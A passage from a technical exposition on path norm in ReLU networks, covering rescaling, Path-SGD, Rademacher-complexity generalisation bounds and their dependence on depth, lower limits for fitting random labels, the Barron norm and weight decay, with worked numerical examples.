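The products 2, 5, 4 and 6 determine the other two, since 10 = 4 × 5 / 2 and 15 = 6 × 5 / 2. These two would become huge if the product in the denominator, here 2, were close to zero. The basis-path norm is therefore the largest of the absolute values of the products in the numerators and the absolute logarithms of the products in the denominators. Here these are 5, 4, 6 and |ln 2| ≈ 0.69, so the norm is 6.

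Zheng and colleagues reported that this measure follows the generalisation gap better than path norm does in wide and deep networks. But its value depends on an arbitrary choice of denominator. If we put the product 10 in the denominator instead, the basis paths have values 10, 4, 5 and 15, and the norm is 15 for the same network.

### Rescaling during training

Rescaling changes neither the function nor the path norm, but it does affect gradient descent. Take the one-unit network v · max(ux, 0) at the input x = 1, and suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in the output. With u = v = 1 and a step size of 1, gradient descent raises both weights to 2, so the output rises from 1 to 4. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the output also starts at 1. But the gradient for each weight has the same size as the other weight, so both weights become 10.1 and the output rises to about 102.

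The optimiser Path-SGD, from the 2015 paper of that name, removes this dependence. Its ℓ2 version divides each weight's gradient by a sum over all the paths through that weight, in which each path contributes the squared product of its other weights. In the example, u = 10 and v = 0.1 then become 20 and 0.2, giving an output of 4, as from the balanced start. In experiments on four image datasets, Neyshabur and colleagues found that an unbalanced start badly slowed ordinary gradient descent but did not affect Path-SGD.

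Lebeurrier and colleagues use the path products to choose a rescaling once, before training begins. They look for the rescaling that makes gradient descent on the weights change the path products as closely as possible to how gradient descent on the path products themselves would. On CIFAR10, fully connected networks rescaled this way reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs.

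### Path norms measured from the starting point

Recent work has also combined path norm with other ways of bounding the generalisation gap. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and measure how far the weights into each hidden unit have moved during training. For a single output, their measure is

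sum over hidden units of |outgoing weight| · (Euclidean distance of the incoming weights from their starting values).

Suppose that, in the worked example, training started with weights of (1, −1) into A and (2, 0) into B. Each unit's incoming weights have moved a distance of 1, so the measure is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. With starting weights of zero, it would be 2√5 + 3, or about 7.5. Lei and Xie found that the distance-based version was also substantially smaller in trained networks. Their results also hold for smooth activation functions, but the measure is no longer invariant to rescaling. If we rescale A by 10 and keep the same starting weights, it rises from 3 to 5.2.

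Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, brought rescaling invariance to PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to networks with random weights. These bounds depend on the distance between the distribution of the weights after training and a distribution fixed beforehand. Rescaling a single unit can make that distance arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. Rouchouse and colleagues proved that the bounds can instead use the distance between the distributions of the path products and signs, which is never larger. Nobody has a practical way to compute this second distance in general, so they search for the rescaling that minimises the first. In their experiments this typically cut the distance to about a quarter and roughly halved the bound, making some vacuous bounds informative.

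## How path norm bounds the generalisation gap

Let F be the class of all ReLU networks of a fixed depth D and any width, with one output and a path norm of at most r. The margin bound for two labels converts an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity R̂(F) into an upper bound on test error, so the main step is to bound R̂(F). The bound on R̂(F) is proportional to r, shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples, and does not depend on the number of hidden units.

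For a function g and random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, let

T(g) = σ₁g(x₁) + … + σₙg(xₙ)

be the total agreement between g and the signs on the training inputs. Then n · R̂(F) is the average over the signs of the largest T(f) in the class. T is linear, so T(2g − 3h) = 2T(g) − 3T(h), and the proof uses this repeatedly.

### The proof for depth 2

E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, write out the proof for networks with one hidden layer of m units,

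f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x).

The path norm of such a network is |a₁|‖w₁‖₁ + … + |aₘ|‖wₘ‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of w.

The proof first uses the contraction lemma to bound the complexity of the ramp loss by R̂(F)/γ, as in the margin bound, where R̂(F) is the complexity of the network's output. The labels drop out because the margin is the output times the label yᵢ, and σᵢyᵢ is a random sign just as σᵢ is.

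The contraction lemma is needed again for the ReLU, and its proof is short. Let g be a function of one number with |g(s) − g(t)| ≤ |s − t| for all s and t. The lemma states that applying g to every output in a class does not raise the class's Rademacher complexity. Fix all the signs except σₙ, and let V(f) be the sum of the first n − 1 terms. Averaging over the two values of σₙ gives half of

sup over f of [ V(f) + g(f(xₙ)) ] + sup over h of [ V(h) − g(h(xₙ)) ].

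For any pair f and h, the two terms with g add up to at most |f(xₙ) − h(xₙ)|. Swapping f and h changes neither this absolute value nor V(f) + V(h), so we can let f be the function with the larger output at xₙ and drop the absolute value. The result is the original expression without g in the last term. Repeating the argument for the other inputs removes g from every term.

Next, rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1, as in the proof that path norm is the smallest product of per-unit norms. The worked example with units A and B and a path norm of 9 becomes

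6 max(x₁/3 − 2x₂/3, 0) − 3 max(x₁, 0).

In general, f = c₁φ(u₁·x) + … + cₘφ(uₘ·x), where every uₖ has norm 1 and |c₁| + … + |cₘ| ≤ r.

Now r comes out. By linearity, T(f) is a weighted sum of the agreements of the single units. A weighted sum whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most r cannot exceed r times the largest absolute value among its terms. Therefore

n · R̂(F) ≤ r · E [ sup over ‖u‖₁ ≤ 1 of |T(φ(u·x))| ].

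The bound stops depending on width at this point, because spreading the allowed norm over many units never gives a higher total agreement than putting all of it on the best unit. If the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have signs +1, −1 and +1, the two rescaled units of the example have agreements of 1/3 and 2, so the network's total agreement is 6 × 1/3 − 3 × 2 = −4. Dropping the first unit and giving the second an outgoing weight of 6 + 3 = 9 would raise the total to 18.

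The absolute value is needed because a unit's outgoing weight can be negative, so a unit that disagrees strongly with the signs is as useful as one that agrees. The largest |T| is at most the largest T plus the largest −T, since both are at least 0 (u = 0 gives T = 0). Flipping all the signs turns one into the other without changing the signs' distribution, so they have the same average. Removing the absolute value therefore introduces a factor of 2. The ReLU φ can then be removed by contraction, because |φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ |s − t|.

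What remains is a linear problem. With z = σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, the largest value of u·z for ‖u‖₁ ≤ 1 is the largest of the 2d numbers z₁, −z₁, …, z_d, −z_d. To bound its average, take any λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, so exp(λ · average of the maximum) is at most the average of exp(λ · maximum), which is at most the sum of the averages of all 2d exponentials. Each zⱼ is a sum of n independent terms, each +t or −t for some t no larger than B in absolute value. For one term, the average of exp(λσt) is (exp(λt) + exp(−λt))/2, which is at most exp(λ²B²/2). Multiplying over n terms, adding over 2d numbers, taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

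average of the maximum ≤ ln(2d)/λ + λnB²/2.

The best choice, λ = √(2 ln(2d)/n)/B, makes the right-hand side B√(2n ln(2d)). Putting the steps together,

R̂(F) ≤ 2rB √( 2 ln(2d) / n ).

This bound is twice the one for linear predictors with an ℓ1 norm of at most r. For general inputs, it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Since u·x = φ(u·x) − φ(−u·x), the class contains every linear predictor with an ℓ1 norm of at most r/2. The complexity of those predictors nearly reaches its own upper bound when the input coordinates are independent random signs and d and n are large.

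The contraction step works for any activation function that doesn't amplify differences, but the rescaling step needs φ(ct) = cφ(t) for positive c, which smooth activation functions do not satisfy. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives a bound of the same form for depth-2 networks without requiring this property. It uses a path-based norm adapted to the activation function, and a constant in the bound also depends on that function.

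### A factor of 2 for each hidden layer

The same steps work for any depth. Rescaling from the input side gives every hidden unit an ℓ1 norm of at most 1 and makes the output unit's ℓ1 norm equal to the path norm. So every function in F is r times a function in N_D, the class of depth-D networks in which every unit, including the output, has an ℓ1 norm of at most 1.

A network in N_D computes c₁φ(h₁(x)) + c₂φ(h₂(x)) + …, where the absolute values of the c's add up to at most 1 and every hₖ belongs to N_(D−1). As before, the best choice puts all the weight on one hₖ, removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2, and contraction removes the ReLU. Hence R̂(N_D) ≤ 2R̂(N_(D−1)). After D − 1 rounds only linear predictors are left, and

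R̂(F) ≤ 2^(D−1) · rB √( 2 ln(2d) / n ).

Neyshabur and colleagues proved this in 2015 with a slightly larger constant. Their bound covers any feed-forward graph of depth D, including those with skip connections. Each extra layer doubles the bound, so keeping it the same takes four times as many examples. At depth 10, getting the same bound as for a linear predictor with the same norm takes about 262,000 times as many examples.

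They also showed that an argument of this kind cannot avoid exponential growth with depth, because adding a ReLU layer can raise the complexity even when all the norms are at most 1. Their example has three inputs and two functions, with outputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The larger of the two functions' absolute agreements with random signs averages 1.5. Another layer can take half the difference of the functions, (0.5, −0.5, 0), and apply the ReLU to get (0.5, 0, 0). For the signs (−1, −1, +1), both original functions have an absolute agreement of 0, while the new one has 0.5. Including the new function raises the average to 1.625. This is far less than a doubling, but an argument that bounds one layer at a time has to allow for some growth at every layer.

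The factor of 2 disappears if the activation function satisfies φ(−t) = −φ(t), because a class built from such units contains the negative of each of its functions, so the absolute value makes no difference. The ReLU does not have this symmetry.

### Moving the factors into a logarithm

Golowich and colleagues found a way to keep the factors from multiplying the bound. They apply the whole argument to exp(λT(f)) instead of T(f). By the same convexity argument as for the maximum over coordinates,

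n · R̂(F) ≤ (1/λ) · ln E [ sup over f in F of exp(λT(f)) ].

Removing an absolute value now uses exp(λ|t|) ≤ exp(λt) + exp(−λt), which doubles the bound on the average of the exponentials inside the logarithm. Contraction also holds inside the exponential and adds no further factor. Peeling off D − 1 hidden layers therefore multiplies this bound by 2^(D−1), and the logarithm turns that factor into an added (D − 1) ln 2. The maximum over the 2d signed coordinates adds ln(2d), as before.

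Golowich's team used this to bound networks by the product of their per-unit ℓ1 norms. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, put the path norm in place of the product, using the same rescaling as above. Counting one factor of 2 for each of the D weight matrices, they obtained

R̂(F) ≤ rB √( 2(D ln 2 + ln(2d)) / n ).

For layered networks with one output, limiting the product and limiting the path norm give the same class of functions, but the path norm can be computed without searching for the best rescaling.

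The table compares the two limits for inputs with 2,352 coordinates, the size of a cropped CIFAR10 image. Each entry is the number that multiplies rB/√n.

| Depth D | Factor of 2 for each hidden layer | Factors inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 33 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 |

The exponential is close to the best function for this purpose. A faster-growing function would have an inverse that grows more slowly than the logarithm, making the dependence on depth even weaker. But the proof would need to bound the average of that function over the random signs, which Golowich and colleagues describe as difficult.

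They also argue that a satisfactory bound should not depend on depth. A chain of layers with one unit each computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit, so its complexity cannot grow with its length. They removed the depth from the bound based on the product of Frobenius norms, provided that the product of spectral norms is not too small, but the resulting bound shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/√n.

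*A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks* (E, Ma and Wang, 2019) bounds the Rademacher complexity of residual networks using a weighted path norm, with no further factor for depth or width. The weighted norm multiplies each path product by 3 for every ReLU on the path, but most paths in a residual network skip many of the ReLUs. For example, if a single signal passes through 100 blocks that each add 0.01 times a ReLU of the signal, the ordinary path norm is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and the weighted one is 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19. In a fully connected network every path goes through D − 1 ReLUs, so the weighted norm is 3^(D−1) times the ordinary one and the exponential dependence on depth returns.

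### Pooling, biases and several outputs

The proofs so far peel off one layer at a time, in networks with only ReLU units and one output. Gonon and colleagues extended the argument to the broader class of networks for which they had defined path norm. Let L be the most that the loss can change when the vector of scores moves by a distance of 1, and let k be the number of outputs. If B is at least 1, then on average over training samples

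test loss − training loss ≤ 4LCrB / √n, where

C = √( D ln((3 + 2P)K) + ln( dk(3 + 2P)/(1 + P) ) ).

P is the number of kinds of max-pooling in the network (taking the largest value, the second largest and so on), and K is the largest number of values that any pooling unit compares. Without pooling, P = 0, K = 1 and C = √(D ln 3 + ln(3dk)). For the cross-entropy loss, L = √2.

The proof had to overcome three obstacles. First, a general network has no layers to peel off, so the proof peels off units instead, using a new contraction lemma that also covers units that select one of their inputs. Second, different kinds of unit need different treatment, so each step sorts the units by kind. This changes the 2 in the earlier proof to 3 + 2P. Third, a limit on the path norm does not limit any single weight, so the proof normalises the incoming weights of every unit, as earlier proofs did.

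Biases increase the bound only slightly. A bias is the same as a weight from an extra input that always equals 1, so d becomes d + 1. The theorem does not cover biases in the max-pooling units.

C grows slowly with the size of the network. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, which has about 150,000 input coordinates and 1,000 classes, C is about 9. It can be smaller if all the max-pooling units sit in a few layers that no connection skips, as in residual networks. Each pooling layer then adds ln K once, whereas otherwise every layer of the network adds it. For ResNet152, this reduces the part of C that depends on depth from about 24 to 13.

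The theorem does not apply directly to the number of classification errors, but a margin gets around this, as it does for two labels. On average over training samples,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 8CrB / (γ√n).

The margin is a difference between two scores, so the margin loss can change by up to 2/γ when each score moves by 1, which accounts for the 8.

### Approximating a network by sampling its paths

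Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019), in *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling*, derive bounds of this type without peeling. They divide the absolute path products by the path norm and treat the results as probabilities. In the example, dividing the products 2, 4 and 3 by the path norm of 9 gives probabilities of 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. One can draw a path backwards from the output, choosing unit A with probability 6/9 or unit B with probability 3/9. From A, the path continues to x₁ with probability 1/3 and to x₂ with probability 2/3.

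Drawing M paths and counting how often each connection occurs gives a simpler network. If ten draws hit the three paths 2, 5 and 3 times, the new network is

9 · [ 0.7 max(2x₁/7 − 5x₂/7, 0) − 0.3 max(x₁, 0) ],

with path products of 1.8, −4.5 and −2.7 in place of 2, −4 and −3. More draws give a closer approximation. For inputs between −1 and 1, an earlier theorem by Barron and Klusowski limits the typical (root mean square) difference between the two outputs to

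(r/√M) · (1 + sum over hidden layers of √p₁ + √p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that a path passes through each unit of the layer. In the example, the hidden layer contributes √(2/3) + √(1/3) = 1.39, so the typical difference is at most 21.5/√M, or 0.22 for 10,000 draws. A layer's contribution is at least 1, when all paths pass through one unit, and at most the square root of the layer's width.

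M draws can produce only finitely many networks, because each has at most DM nonzero weights and each weight comes from a ratio of counts. Every network with a limited path norm is close to one of these, so a version of the bound for finite classes applies, with an allowance for the approximation error. A larger M reduces this error but increases the number of possible networks, and the proof balances the two. Theisen and colleagues extended the method to several outputs, convolutional layers and other norms of the path products. Their bounds also avoid exponential growth with depth.

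### From a class of networks to one trained network

All of these bounds require choosing r before seeing the data. As with linear predictors, the solution is to divide the class into subclasses by norm.

E, Ma and Wu use the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and allow the bound for level l to fail with probability δ/(cl²). Here c = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.645, so the probabilities add up to δ. Each trained network uses the lowest level that is not below its path norm. Since that level is less than r + 1, E and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ for every network of depth 2 and inputs between −1 and 1,

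gap in the loss ≤ 4A(r + 1) √( 2 ln(2d)/n ) + U √( 2 ln(2c(r + 1)²/δ) / n ),

where r is now the path norm of the trained network, the loss is at most U, and it changes by at most A when the output changes by 1.

In classification the margin threshold γ also has to be chosen, preferably after looking at the trained network. One union covers both numbers. Dividing the output weights by γ changes no prediction, but it divides the path norm and every margin by γ. The ramp loss with threshold γ then equals the ramp loss of the new network with threshold 1. So it is enough to take levels of r/γ. Combined with Barron and Klusowski's limit, this gives a complete bound for two labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network of depth D and every γ > 0 satisfy

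test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training sample + 2lB √( 2(D ln 2 + ln(2d)) / n ) + 3√( ln(2cl²/δ) / 2n ),

where l is r/γ rounded up to a whole number.

Other norm-based bounds need a similar step. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it for bounds based on spectral norms. The proof adds random noise to the weights, and the right amount of noise depends on the geometric mean of the layers' spectral norms. Since this mean is unknown before training, the proof derives a bound for each value on a grid and combines them with a union bound.

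### A numerical example

For example, a ReLU network with three hidden layers, so D = 4, might be trained to separate two equally common classes of images. The training set has n = 50,000 images, each with d = 2,352 coordinates of absolute value at most B = 1. If the trained network has a path norm of r = 28 and we choose γ = 5, then r/γ is 5.6 and l is 6.

The square root in the complexity term is √(2(2.77 + 8.46)/50,000), or 0.0212. Doubling it gives 4.24 percentage points for each unit of l, or 25.4 points for l = 6. With δ = 0.05, the confidence term adds 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 without the union over levels. If the average ramp loss on the training images is 2%, the test error is at most 30%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the bound is informative, though probably far from the true error.

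| r/γ, rounded up | Complexity term (points) | Confidence term (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 28.1 |
| 11 | 46.6 | 2.8 | 49.5 |
| 22 | 93.3 | 3.1 | 96.3 |
| 100 | 424 | 3.5 | 427 |

Once r/γ exceeds 11, the bound is no better than guessing, even if the ramp loss is zero. Above 22, the bound on test error exceeds 100%. No score can exceed rB in absolute value, so if r/γ is below 1, every training example has a margin below γ and counts as at least partly wrong. With these numbers, the bound can therefore be useful only for r/γ between about 1 and 11. With a factor of 2 for each hidden layer, the complexity term would add 29 points for each unit of l, and the bound would already be useless at l = 2.

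More data slowly widens the range of r/γ for which the bound is informative. For a network with r/γ = 100, the bound falls below 50 points only at about 3.7 million examples. Real networks can be much further out of range, by about 30 orders of magnitude for a standard ResNet18. The bound also implies that a network that fits random labels from two classes almost always has a large r/γ, because its generalisation gap is about 50 points.

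### A bound that does not need the trained weights

The bounds above cannot be used to predict whether training will produce a small path norm. E and colleagues therefore also proved a bound that depends on the function to be learned instead of the trained weights. It applies to depth-2 networks whose training loss includes a penalty proportional to the path norm.

Suppose the target function can be written as an average of possibly infinitely many ReLU units a(w)φ(w·x), where each w has an ℓ1 norm of 1. Let G be the smallest possible root mean square of the outgoing weights a(w) over all such representations. Drawing m units at random from the average and giving each an outgoing weight of a(w)/m produces a network that approximates the target. E and colleagues show that at least one such network has a mean squared error of at most 3G²/m and a path norm of at most 2G.

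This reference network limits how badly training can do. Training minimises the squared loss plus λ(r + 1), with λ at least 4√(2 ln(2d)/n), so the trained network's penalised loss is no higher than the reference network's. By the union bound, the penalty is also large enough to cover the trained network's generalisation gap, apart from small terms. The trained network's test loss is therefore at most the reference network's penalised loss plus those terms. For labels without noise and G ≥ 1, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

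G²/m + λG + (G + √ln(n/δ)) / √n.

A wider network only improves this limit, even when it has far more units than there are training examples.

The simplest target is a single ReLU unit, for which G = 1. E and colleagues fitted such a target in 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions. The error of the penalised networks shrank roughly as 1/n in all three cases, faster than the theorem guarantees. A kernel method with fixed features did much worse as the dimension grew, and its error shrank only as 1/n^0.14 in 1,000 dimensions.

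E and colleagues call the need for a penalty the most unsatisfactory aspect of their result, because practitioners usually train without one. Without it, the proof gives no guarantee that the trained network's path norm stays close to that of the reference network.

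## Why random labels require a larger path norm

The Rademacher bound limits how well networks with a small path norm can match random signs. The same inequality also shows how large the path norm must be in a network that fits random labels. Suppose that, for every way of labelling n inputs with +1 and −1, some depth-2 network with a path norm of at most r fits all the labels with a margin of at least γ. Then the best agreement with the signs is at least γ in every draw, so R̂(F) ≥ γ. Since R̂(F) is also at most 2rB√(2 ln(2d)/n), it follows that

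r/γ ≥ √n / ( 2B √(2 ln(2d)) ).

### The size of the lower limit

Each of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images has d = 3,072 coordinates before cropping, and B can be 1. Then √n is 223.6 and √(2 ln 6,144) is 4.18, so r/γ must be at least 223.6/(2 × 4.18), or about 27.

This number comes from a limit on how well a single hidden unit can match random signs. On average over random signs, the best unit with a path norm of 1 reaches a total agreement of at most 1,870 with the 50,000 signs. A margin of 1 on every image requires a total agreement of 50,000. A network with path norm r has a total agreement at most r times that of the best unit, so r must be at least 50,000/1,870. The argument uses only the average margin, so a network cannot avoid the limit by fitting a few images with small margins.

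Barron and Klusowski's version of the Rademacher bound reduces the constant from 8.35 to 4.50 at depth 2, which raises the limit from 27 to about 50. Their bound grows slightly with depth, so the limit falls to about 40 at depth 10.

These numbers hold if networks with path norm r can fit every labelling, but an experiment draws the labels only once. Flipping the sign of one label changes the best agreement by at most 2rB/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. With the better constant, at least 95% of labellings at depth 2 require an r/γ of 32 or more.

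The limit doubles when the number of examples quadruples, so (r/γ)² grows in proportion to n. Neyshabur and colleagues expected this in their 2017 comparison of complexity measures, because fitting each additional random label requires more capacity. With real labels they expected only small increases, since a network that has learned the true relationship already fits most new examples.

### How close a network can come to the limit

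In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) proved a similar lower bound on the sum, over hidden units, of the absolute value of the outgoing weight times the Euclidean norm of the incoming weights and bias. For inputs of norm 1, some labellings require this sum to be at least √n/8, even if the network removes only half of the squared error.

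They also constructed networks that come close to this limit. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a total of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to fit any labels approximately. Other ways of memorising need much larger weights. A construction with only about 4n/d hidden units has a total of at least order n²/√d on random data. For 50,000 inputs with 3,072 coordinates each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this total is about 45 million, compared with 224 for the first construction.

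When the inputs are crowded together, every network that fits random labels has a path norm far above the Rademacher limit. Suppose 100 mangoes lie 0.01 apart on a scale of softness, each with a random label. About 50 neighbouring pairs have opposite labels. For a margin of 1, the output has to change by 2 across each of these pairs, which takes a slope of at least 200. These changes alternate between up and down, so the slope has to change by at least 400 about 50 times, or 20,000 in total. Each hidden unit can change the slope only once, by the product of its two weights, so the path norm is at least about 20,000, while the Rademacher limit for this example is about 3.

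### A large path norm without poor generalisation

A network whose path norm is far above the lower limit can still generalise well. Adding two hidden units that cancel each other can raise the path norm to any value without changing any prediction. In 2018, E and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. It reached a test accuracy of 98.8% with a path norm of about 14,000, while the lower limit for random labels on the same 60,000 images is about 32 times the margin.

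The limit also does not show that real labels need a smaller path norm than random ones. According to Neyshabur and his co-authors, a complexity measure can explain good generalisation only if networks of low complexity can fit real data and training favours such networks.

### Real labels and the Barron norm

Theorists usually study the first condition by assuming that a fixed target function generates the labels. If a network with a path norm of 5 computes this function exactly, it fits any number of examples, so the required path norm never exceeds 5.

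The Barron norm extends this idea to functions that no finite network computes exactly. Both the Barron norm and the quantity G in the bound by E and colleagues come from writing the target as an average of ReLU units a(w)φ(w·x). G is the smallest root mean square of the outgoing weights a(w), and the Barron norm is the smallest average of |a(w)|, so it is never larger than G. The Barron norm of a finite network is at most its path norm.

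The reference network in that bound, made of m units sampled from the average, has a path norm of at most 2G for any n and m. Averaged over all draws of the units, the mean squared error is at most G²/m and the path norm is at most G. By Markov's inequality, at most a third of the draws have an error above 3G²/m and at most half have a path norm above 2G, so at least one draw in six gives a network within both limits.

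E and colleagues also bounded the path norm of a network trained with a path-norm penalty. With 95% probability, the trained network's path norm is at most about 9 when the target has G = 1, there are 50,000 noise-free examples with 3,072 coordinates, the network has at least 1,000 hidden units, and the penalty is the weakest that the theorem allows. This bound stays about the same as n grows, provided that the width grows at least as fast as √n.

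Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, study networks that fit the labels exactly with the smallest possible norm. Their norm is a variant of the Barron norm that gives less weight to units active on only a small part of the input space. The solution's norm never exceeds the target's, however many points it has to fit, because the target fits them all. They also recall the converse result that if networks with a bounded path norm converge to a continuous function, that function has a finite Barron norm. Networks with a bounded path norm can therefore approximate a target ever more closely if and only if its Barron norm is finite.

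### What the theory assumes about the data

A function has a finite Barron norm if its high-frequency components are weak enough. To check this, one can break the function into waves, multiply each wave's amplitude by the square of its frequency, and add up the results. If the total is finite, so is the Barron norm.

For classification, the classes also have to be separated by a gap. Suppose a mango is good if its softness is above 0.5 and bad otherwise. If softness can take any value, a larger sample will contain good and bad mangoes that are closer together, so the slope needed for a margin of 1 grows without limit. But if no mango has a softness between 0.45 and 0.55, the function 20(x − 0.5) has a margin of at least 1 on every mango. Two hidden units can compute it with a path norm of 60, including biases, for any number of examples.

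E and colleagues suggest a general form of this assumption, in which some function with finite norm G gives every possible input a margin of at least 1. *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* (2020) similarly states its results for classes whose complexity, measured by the Barron norm, is at most Q. The theorems do not show that photographs of cats and dogs meet such a condition with a small Q.

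Learning is much easier when the target has a bounded Barron norm. *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (Li, Liu and Shi, 2026) studies depth-2 networks trained with a path-norm penalty, with the ReLU raised to a power s. For the ordinary ReLU, s = 1, the mean squared error for such targets shrinks like n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to a logarithmic factor. This is faster than n^(−1/2) in every dimension d. If one knows only that the target's values and slope are bounded, the best possible rate is n^(−2/(d+2)).

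| Input coordinates d | Data needed to halve the error, bounded Barron norm | Data needed to halve the error, bounded slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | 3.4 times as much | 64 times as much |
| 100 | 3.9 times as much | 2⁵¹ times as much |

The comparison leaves out logarithms and constants, and the constants can depend on d. Li, Liu and Shi also proved that no method can improve on either rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Their upper bounds assume that the noise in the labels is independent of the input and rarely large.

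Fitting noisy labels exactly requires a larger path norm, even when the target is simple. Suppose each label is the target's value plus or minus 0.2, with a random sign. If a network fits these labels exactly, the difference between the network and the target fits the random signs with a margin of 0.2. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the network's path norm and the target's Barron norm must add up to at least 0.2 × 27, or about 5. With five million examples, the sum must be at least 54. A penalty on the path norm avoids this increase by letting the network miss the noisy labels. Gradient descent can sometimes have the same effect without a penalty. For networks with a single input, *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) constructs a noisy regression problem in which, given enough data, no solution that is stable for gradient descent at a given step size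 fits the labels exactly.

### Weight decay as a path-norm penalty

The second condition is that training favours networks with a small path norm. Weight decay does this indirectly for depth-2 networks by adding λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. A hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a contributes a² + ‖w‖² to this sum, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm.

Rescaling the unit by c changes this to a²/c² + c²‖w‖² and leaves the loss alone. The two terms always have the product a²‖w‖², so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at c² = |a|/‖w‖, where the sum is 2|a|‖w‖. At the best rescaling, the penalty is therefore

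λ · ( |a₁|‖w₁‖ + |a₂|‖w₂‖ + … + |aₘ|‖wₘ‖ ).

The path products through a unit are a times the entries of w, so their Euclidean norm is |a|‖w‖. Weight decay thus penalises the sum of these norms over the hidden units, which is an ℓ2 form of path norm. In the worked example with units A and B, this sum is about 7.5, between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 path norms. The ℓ1 path norm can be up to √d times the sum, or about 55 times for 3,072 coordinates.

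*PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that minimising the loss with weight decay or with a path-norm penalty gives the same networks, up to rescaling. It extends the result to deeper networks by pairing adjacent layers, but each product then covers only two layers. The link between weight decay and path norm weakens with depth, as a chain of D single weights shows. If the product of the weights is p, their smallest possible sum of squares is D|p|^(2/D). Raising p from 1 to 1,000 raises this minimum from 2 to 2,000 at depth 2, but only from 10 to about 40 at depth 10. Weight decay therefore does little to discourage large path products in deep networks.

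The total in Bubeck's lower bound is the same sum with biases included, so the weight-decay penalty for memorising random labels grows like √n. This penalty can still be small at usual strengths of weight decay. With λ = 0.0005 and a total of √n/8, or 28 for 50,000 examples, it is 0.014. A network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 1 on labels of ±1, so memorising them would give a lower regularised loss even if the total were fifty times larger. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that default weight decay did not stop most of their networks from fitting random labels.

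Training may not reach the minimum of the penalised loss. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the minimum-norm solution an idealised view of gradient training, particularly with weight decay. But gradient training with weight decay does balance a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that with very small steps, the difference a² − ‖w‖² shrinks by the factor exp(−2λt) over a training time t, where a is the outgoing weight and w contains the incoming weights and the bias. Without weight decay, the difference stays constant.

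Reducing the products can take much longer than fitting the data. Xu's team trained a network with 200 hidden units on four points from a simple function. The training loss reached its minimum after 447 epochs, but the products |a|‖w‖ kept shrinking until about epoch 16,000. The error on new points also fell long after the network had fitted the training data. By epoch 80,000 the units had gathered around a few directions, and the learned function was close to the target.

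The minimisers of the penalised loss can use few hidden units, but according to Yang and colleagues, gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds them. Their algorithm, PathProx, works on the products directly. It keeps each unit's incoming weights at norm 1, shrinks the outgoing weights at every step and sets them to zero once they fall below a threshold. In their experiments it lowered the penalised loss faster than ordinary training and left fewer units active.

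### Path-SGD

Path-SGD accounts for path norm through the size of its steps instead of a penalty. An ordinary gradient step balances lowering the loss against the squared change in the weights. Path-SGD replaces the squared change in the weights with the squared change in the path products, which it approximates by treating each weight as if the others stayed fixed. This adds about as much computation as processing one more training example per batch, or about 1% for batches of 100.

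In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Even from a balanced start, Path-SGD often reached the same training and test error in fewer epochs. Its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, although ordinary stochastic gradient descent did slightly better on CIFAR-100. With dropout, Path-SGD learned much faster on every dataset except MNIST, and generalised better.

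Neyshabur's team suggested that Path-SGD finds solutions that generalise better, even among those with zero training error. The test errors fit this explanation but do not show that the solutions had smaller path norms. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports that Path-SGD also generalised better than gradient descent in recurrent networks, which process sequences.

### Training with a path-norm penalty

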